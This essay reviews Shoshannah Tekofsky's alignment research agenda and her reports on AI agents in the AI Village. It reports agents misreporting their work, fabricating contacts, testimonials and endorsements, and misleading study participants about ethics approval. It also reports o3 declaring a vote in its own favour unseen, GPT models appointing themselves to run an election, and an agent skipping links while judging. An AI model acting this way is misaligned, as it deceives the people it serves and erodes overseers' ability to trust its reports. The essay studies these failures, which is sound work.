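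Daniel Kokotajlo objected to Tekofsky's claim that humanity is far more intelligent than any one person. He agreed that humanity has broader knowledge and is better at building rockets, but argued that it is worse than the best individuals at pursuing long-term goals, setting priorities and thinking quickly. She agreed and added his comment as a footnote. Another reader found it circular to treat humanity as a model of alignment when humanity might build the AI that destroys it. A third replied that people do intend to survive, and that such a disaster would come from not knowing which designs are safe.

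She proposed six experiments:

- recruiting leading thinkers from other fields
- selecting researchers by traits that predict success
- training researchers in those traits
- building platforms that help researchers combine their ideas
- using crowds to evaluate AI output
- modelling the mechanisms behind human bonds, such as that between parent and child

One of her models was Foldit, an online game in which players solve protein-folding puzzles. She argued that such a system can grow without the usual difficulties of coordination if everyone has the same incentives and the task divides into small pieces that fit together. But Foldit scores proposed protein shapes automatically, and nobody has a comparable way to score proposed solutions to alignment.

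### The evidence on group intelligence

Tekofsky concluded that coordination is the main bottleneck. Her chief scientific evidence was a 2010 study by Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues, *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*. They gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, which the researchers attributed to a general factor, *c*, analogous to general intelligence in individuals. Tekofsky reports that group performance correlated at 0.26 with members' average social sensitivity, 0.19 with the highest individual intelligence in the group, and 0.15 with average intelligence.

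These figures are a weak basis for her conclusion. Social sensitivity accounts for about 7% of the variance and average intelligence for about 2%. With 192 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.14, which is more than the 0.11 gap between them. Social sensitivity is also a trait of individual members, so in her scheme it belongs under quality. Groups in the study also did better when members shared speaking turns more equally, which is closer to what she means by coordination.

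Later research weakened the study itself. A commenter pointed Tekofsky to a 2017 paper by Bates and Gupta. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking did not help. Tekofsky replied that she would look into it the following week, but she does not return to it in her later forum comments, listed up to May 2025 in *All of Shoshannah Tekofsky's Comments + Replies*.

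In *g versus c* (2021), Rowe and colleagues combined 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the collective intelligence factor every time they tried, but all independent attempts had partly or completely failed. The factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks across eight samples, while members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06 across five. But Woolley and her collaborators had run all but one of the studies behind the 0.26 figure, and earlier meta-analyses had found a correlation of 0.28 between average intelligence and group performance. About 80% of the samples were too small to detect effects of that size reliably. Rowe and colleagues advised organisations not to rely on the factor without better evidence.

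They also discuss a reanalysis by Credé and Howardson, who concluded that the data do not support a general factor across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, still describe the factor's structure as unsettled. The measure of social sensitivity is also in doubt. It asks people to read emotions from photographs of eyes, and many score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 paper on pairs.

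Coordination may still matter even if there is no general factor of collective intelligence. *Do groups of smart people perform better*, an LSE blog post about an independent study of online groups, concludes that performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on how intelligent they are. That supports improving communication for a particular kind of work. Most of Tekofsky's experiments do not depend on a general factor, though her reason for ranking coordination above individual ability does.

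### Selecting researchers from their writing

For the selection experiment, Tekofsky planned to give a language model papers and essays by more and less successful alignment researchers and have it extract traits that distinguish the two groups. Funders and training programmes could then select for those traits. As in her thesis, she aimed to infer people's traits from what they produce.

She tried a small version with GPT-4, using summaries of two Alignment Forum posts about language models, one with many upvotes and one with few. The first traits it extracted were wordy and unhelpful. Asking for short descriptions with explicit scores worked better. GPT-4 then correctly guessed which post was more popular. Its explanation was that the popular post's findings were exceptionally novel, while the other post would mainly interest specialists.

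Tekofsky called the results promising, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right. If GPT-4 could pick the more popular post 70% of the time, it would take about fifty pairs of posts to show this with reasonable confidence. She recognised that the posts should also be newer than the model's training data.

A larger problem is that her target changed from good research to popular research. Upvotes contain some information, because informed readers are more likely to reward a sound argument than an obvious mistake. But they also depend on the author's reputation, the topic, the style and how many people can follow the post. As GPT-4's own explanation shows, work for specialists can be excellent and still attract few votes. Tekofsky's ideas as a beginner scored far higher than her much more careful review of OpenAI's plan. Selecting researchers by predicted votes would also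 reward them for seeking applause, which she had tried to guard against in her own research rules. Ratings by experts who do not know the author, or a check on which results later researchers built on, would be slower but closer to what she wanted to measure.

### Testing a plan by having people rework it

The crowd experiment was meant to replace AI assistants with groups of people. It borrows from particle swarm optimisation, an algorithm in which many points search a space of possible solutions, each guided by what it finds nearby and by the others' results. Here the points would be human evaluators. An AI produces a plan, and a procedure adds a controlled amount of noise to make many altered versions. Each person receives a different version and improves it step by step. If they all arrive at the same plan, it is probably the best one by human standards. Otherwise, the original was not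 obviously the best and may have contained deception or manipulation.

The noise is meant to break up any wording or structure that the AI crafted to mislead. The method would also limit the complexity of the plans adopted, since people would carry out only what they could reconstruct. Tekofsky intended to start with plans from GPT-4 and two parallel attempts at improving them, then add a collaborator, and later more people and harder plans.

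She named three ways the method could fail. Enough noise to remove a deception might also make the plan impossible to reconstruct. The deception might be part of the solution itself, so that people rebuild both together. Groups of people might also be too slow and expensive. The second problem is the most serious, because it follows from Soares's view that deception is useful no matter who is looking for a plan. People who search for what works could converge on a misleading step for the same reason the AI did. She also acknowledged that the method offers no protection against an AI that deceives through actions outside the plan under review.

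Convergence also has a weakness as a test because agreement among people is good evidence only if they work independently, whereas the points in a particle swarm share information. If people talk, they may just follow the most persuasive person. Even independent people can share a blind spot, or settle on two different plans that are equally good. Tekofsky also does not define noise for a written plan. The algorithm usually works on numbers, where a small change has a clear meaning, but deleting one "not" from a plan can reverse it.

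### What became of the agenda

Tekofsky conceded that four of the six experiments in her agenda only help other people do alignment research, and she compared a field full of such projects to a pyramid scheme in which everyone recruits and nobody does the work. She answered that hers targeted neglected areas, and that the experiments on crowds and human bonds address alignment directly. She also expected that a year's work might well produce no positive results, and accepted that risk for much the same reasons she had given earlier in arguing for exploration.

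Finally, people might be able to keep up with AI only by using AI, which the agenda was designed to avoid. Tekofsky replied that AI assistance could later multiply any gain in human intelligence. The 2026 study makes this concession more important, at least for measurable problems. Its agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for each human researcher, and they did no better when they started from human ideas.

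The trial with GPT-4 and two forum posts is the only result she reported in the agenda. Her listed comments up to May 2025 do not mention running any of the six experiments.

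## Her reports on AI agents in the AI Village

About two years after *United We Align*, Tekofsky was publishing reports on AI agents for AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public through concrete examples of what models can do. In February 2026, she said in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that she had been doing this work for the past year. She would therefore have started around the time the AI Village opened on 1 April 2025. She was still publishing reports on the Village in July 2026.

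Besides writing about the agents, she has proposed goals for them and judged their results. At MATS, she supervises junior researchers who analyse the Village's data or run their own versions of it. In *AI Village*, MATS's outline for applicants, she suggests projects such as building a better system for monitoring agents, testing whether a badly behaved agent can corrupt a better one, and testing whether a team of different models can do better than its members working alone. The last question is close to the one behind her 2023 agenda, with AI agents in place of people.

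### How the Village runs

The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also criticised a claim in *United We Align*. Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap* (2025) that he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming it all. AI Digest started with four agents and one shared goal. Its staff still set most of the goals, usually a new one each week, though they regularly let the agents pick.

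Adam Binksmith of AI Digest describes how the agents operate in *How the AI Village works* (2026). Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a place to store code, and all the agents can write to a group chat. A program sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, its own saved notes, recent chat messages and its latest actions. The model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a chat message. The program carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt.

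A model can take in only so much text at once, so every 40 actions the program prompts the agent to write down what to keep, then clears the rest. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so a mistake in them can last for months.

The agents ran for about two hours a day at first, four hours each weekday by June 2026, and eight by July. By June there were more than 15 of them, and the project cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure. Viewers could write in the chat until the summer of 2025, when AI Digest closed it to see what the agents would do without help. Staff now send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week.

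### Two fundraisers

For their first goal, the agents had to raise as much money as they could for a charity of their choice. In 30 days they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. AI Digest swapped in newer models, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. Tekofsky judged it clearly the best of the group.

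People in the chat helped the agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address while trying to thank donors, one person had to point out that debugging would not make the address real. Viewers also distracted the agents by asking for games, travel plans and Spanish-language maths lessons.

In 2026 AI Digest repeated its 2025 fundraiser with much more capable models, which raised $510 in a similar number of hours. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the smaller total mainly to waning human interest, since most of the 2025 donations came from people who were following along. Viewers could no longer chat with the agents or help them, and an AI fundraiser was less novel now that many people used agents at work. The new agents still produced more, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

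They also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, which rarely have money to give. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

The two totals are a poor measure of capability because donations depend on who is watching and how much they care. With sums this small, a few generous people could also change the result. The agents may also have lost some donors because AI Digest had by then told them not to send people unsolicited messages. Tekofsky rejects the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, and compares the Village to anthropology rather than a laboratory experiment. Her explanation is plausible, but the models, the audience and the chat rules all changed together, so the totals cannot show how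 much each mattered. Running the newer agents with the chat open again would at least separate the effect of human help from the rest, although it could not recreate the novelty of the first AI fundraiser.

### The park event and the experiment on people

The agents chose their own next goal, which was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They wrote an interactive story called *Resonance*, and 23 people came to hear it in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Tekofsky described the event in *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* and discussed it again in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), her review of the Village's first nine months.

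OpenAI's o3 caused much of the trouble. It invented a list of 93 contacts, which the other agents treated as real, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. It also said it had a phone and could call venues. When viewers pushed for a vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, it announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted them and found 9 of 13 against o3. The event took place, but people were active in the chat throughout, so it is evidence of what agents can do with help from people.

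Tekofsky called *Research Robots* (2025), her report on a later project with no people in the chat, "a story of a lot of ambition and a lost experimental condition". AI Digest asked the agents to design and run an experiment on human participants. Their plan had 90 experimental conditions and needed more than 200 people, a real laboratory, funding and human researchers. In the end, they recruited 39 people for a study with no control condition.

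Without a control group, nobody could tell whether the experiment affected its participants. The agents showed that they could recruit people with little help, though their audience was often the Village's own viewers. Staff had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. That failure is more serious than the missing control group, because people who believe a false claim about ethics approval cannot properly decide whether to take part.

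### Differences between models

Tekofsky often describes the agents as characters. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025), she treated 11 models from four companies as members of families, each with its own quirks. She contrasted the Big Five personality traits with traits that Anthropic researchers had measured inside language models, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. She based her own descriptions on watching what the agents did. *The AI Village in Numbers* (2025) followed later that month. According to AI Digest's *Village blog*, its main result was that OpenAI had the most polite, most cheerful and most eloquent model.

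Agents that wrote more pleasantly did not get more done. According to Tekofsky's review, Claude models led on nearly every goal in 2025. The two clear exceptions were a debate, which the agents judged and o3 won, and a chess tournament, which DeepSeek's model won by using the chess program Stockfish. OpenAI's models often dropped the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. Google's Gemini models had the strangest ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. During the chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro decided that a tired human was pressing its buttons and needed coffee.

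She told The Cognitive Revolution that she studies the models' inputs and outputs and does not know what happens inside them. Words like "despair" in her reports therefore describe the text an agent produces.

She has less evidence about these characters than she had about video game players. In the thesis she inferred traits from the logged behaviour of thousands of people, whereas in 2025 the Village had one copy of each model, with one set of notes. She acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate a model's tendencies from its history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had repeatedly recorded interface errors in its notes, so it came to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too.

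In a later case, Gemini 3.1 noticed agents talking in circles on social media and noted which threads to avoid. When it shortened its notes, this sensible reminder became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", which anyone who hadn't seen the earlier version would have taken for paranoia.

AI Digest tested one part of the set-up by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that used different software to control its computer. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This suggests that the Village's software does not hold general-purpose agents back much, though it was one comparison with one model, judged by eye.

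Selection is another problem, because vivid episodes make better stories than uneventful ones. Tekofsky said on the podcast that she had seen only small parts of the thousands of hours of agent activity. For the first fundraiser, AI Digest had software summarise about 60 hours, and she drew her general observations from those summaries. Binksmith admits that the staff miss a lot. In June 2026 AI Digest opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and he suggested that they work out which agents exaggerate their success most often. Counting such cases would test the descriptions of the model families much better than collecting more anecdotes.

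### False statements and intent

Tekofsky's most detailed report on the agents' honesty is *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025). Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Some of the emails promoted a tool that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation. Tekofsky compares this to doublethink, which means holding two contradictory beliefs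 without noticing.

Bad information from a colleague does not explain all of the agents' false claims. When the same agents promoted a puzzle game, their emails were fairly accurate at first, but they began inventing things after five to ten emails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up teacher testimonials and player numbers.

Tekofsky names Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent, partly because its emails were truthful. But it sent only seven, and the Claude agents often went about that many emails without a false claim. GPT-5's seven emails included false endorsements, so Gemini's record is some evidence of its honesty, but seven emails are too few to rank the models.

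To tell deliberate falsehoods from mistakes, Tekofsky reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. She counts a falsehood as intentional only if the agent writes that the information is untrue and then uses it anyway. o3's inventions usually don't meet this standard. When it lacked a piece of data, it made up a plausible placeholder, and she suspects that it later shortened its notes and lost the detail that the data was fake.

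In November 2025, Tekofsky reported that nobody at the Village had noticed a single case of intentional deception by an agent. For the 2025 review, AI Digest went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700. On the podcast, she described most of them as saving face, such as when an agent made up a link it could not find or reported doing a task it had not done.

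The figure of one in 1,700 doesn't measure how often agents lie when they have occasion to, since most steps give them none. The search could also miss cases, because a summary may leave out the sentence that reveals intent, and a model may never write its intention down. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented its player numbers, its reasoning mentioned only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". Whether an agent made a mistake or lied makes little difference to someone who receives such an email.

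In 2023 Tekofsky had worried that AI would deceive the people judging its work, and in 2026 she encountered a mild version of this. She asked Claude Opus to pick the best of about 60 news stories from the agents, but it did not open all the links. She tried other models, and saw in DeepSeek's reasoning that it had decided 60 links were too much work, which she could not have told from its answer alone. A month after the podcast she turned to deception between agents in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (2026).

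In response to the emails, AI Digest told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. It later required them to submit each message for approval, and staff now approve only those that offer the recipient substantial value.

### Her conclusions and the newer agents

Tekofsky's main conclusion about 2025 was that the agents improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 matches and made 8 exhibits. These counts don't measure quality, but they fit her observation that later models stayed on task and recovered from setbacks.

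She judged GPT-5.2 too early when she wrote that it had not shown o3's habit of abandoning goals. Nine days later she told The Cognitive Revolution about an election in which the agents were to choose a leader. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all appointed themselves to run the election and took no part in it. In the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 kept busy by repeatedly searching the Village's history. The newer models were more capable, but some of the old distractions continued in a new form.

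She also concluded that working together can help or hurt agents. In a contest to complete video games, agents read in the chat which games others were beating and switched to them, which raised their scores. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared information, each agent kept playing the first game it found. On most other goals, a single agent did about as well as the whole group, though Tekofsky says she only spot-checked this.

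Two reports from July 2026 complicate her finding that false beliefs spread through a group. *Saving Gemini* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that an adversary was attacking its computer. Other agents told it that the attack was not real and talked it out of switching off its firewall. Nine minutes later it accepted that everything worked, and the correction was still in its notes a week afterwards. It went back to its assigned goals but was no better at them, and it now blamed bugs instead of an enemy. The group had spread a false belief in 2025, but in this one case it corrected one.

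The other report, *AIs finetune their own leader*, describes agents that agreed too easily. AI Digest asked five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to train a leader for themselves. They first picked a model too small to use the Village's tools, and on the third day staff told them to use the most capable one available. They trained it on 22 examples, which could at best teach it a style of giving orders. The leader then directed them for 20 hours over five days as they built a dashboard of Village statistics. The dashboard worked, except that it counted a human staff member as a competing model. The agents praised the leader to the end, although they could have voted it out at any time.

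Tekofsky was struck by how little the agents attempted, compared with the 90 conditions planned a year earlier. She suggests that the models may aim for the smallest task a person could have meant, or that dozens of hours of running in the Village may have changed their preferences, and says that one run is not enough to tell which. When she asked fresh copies of some of the models what makes a good leader, they gave more ambitious answers, such as empowering people instead of micromanaging them. That fits the second explanation, but the fresh copies also had a much easier task, since they only had to describe a good leader, not train one.
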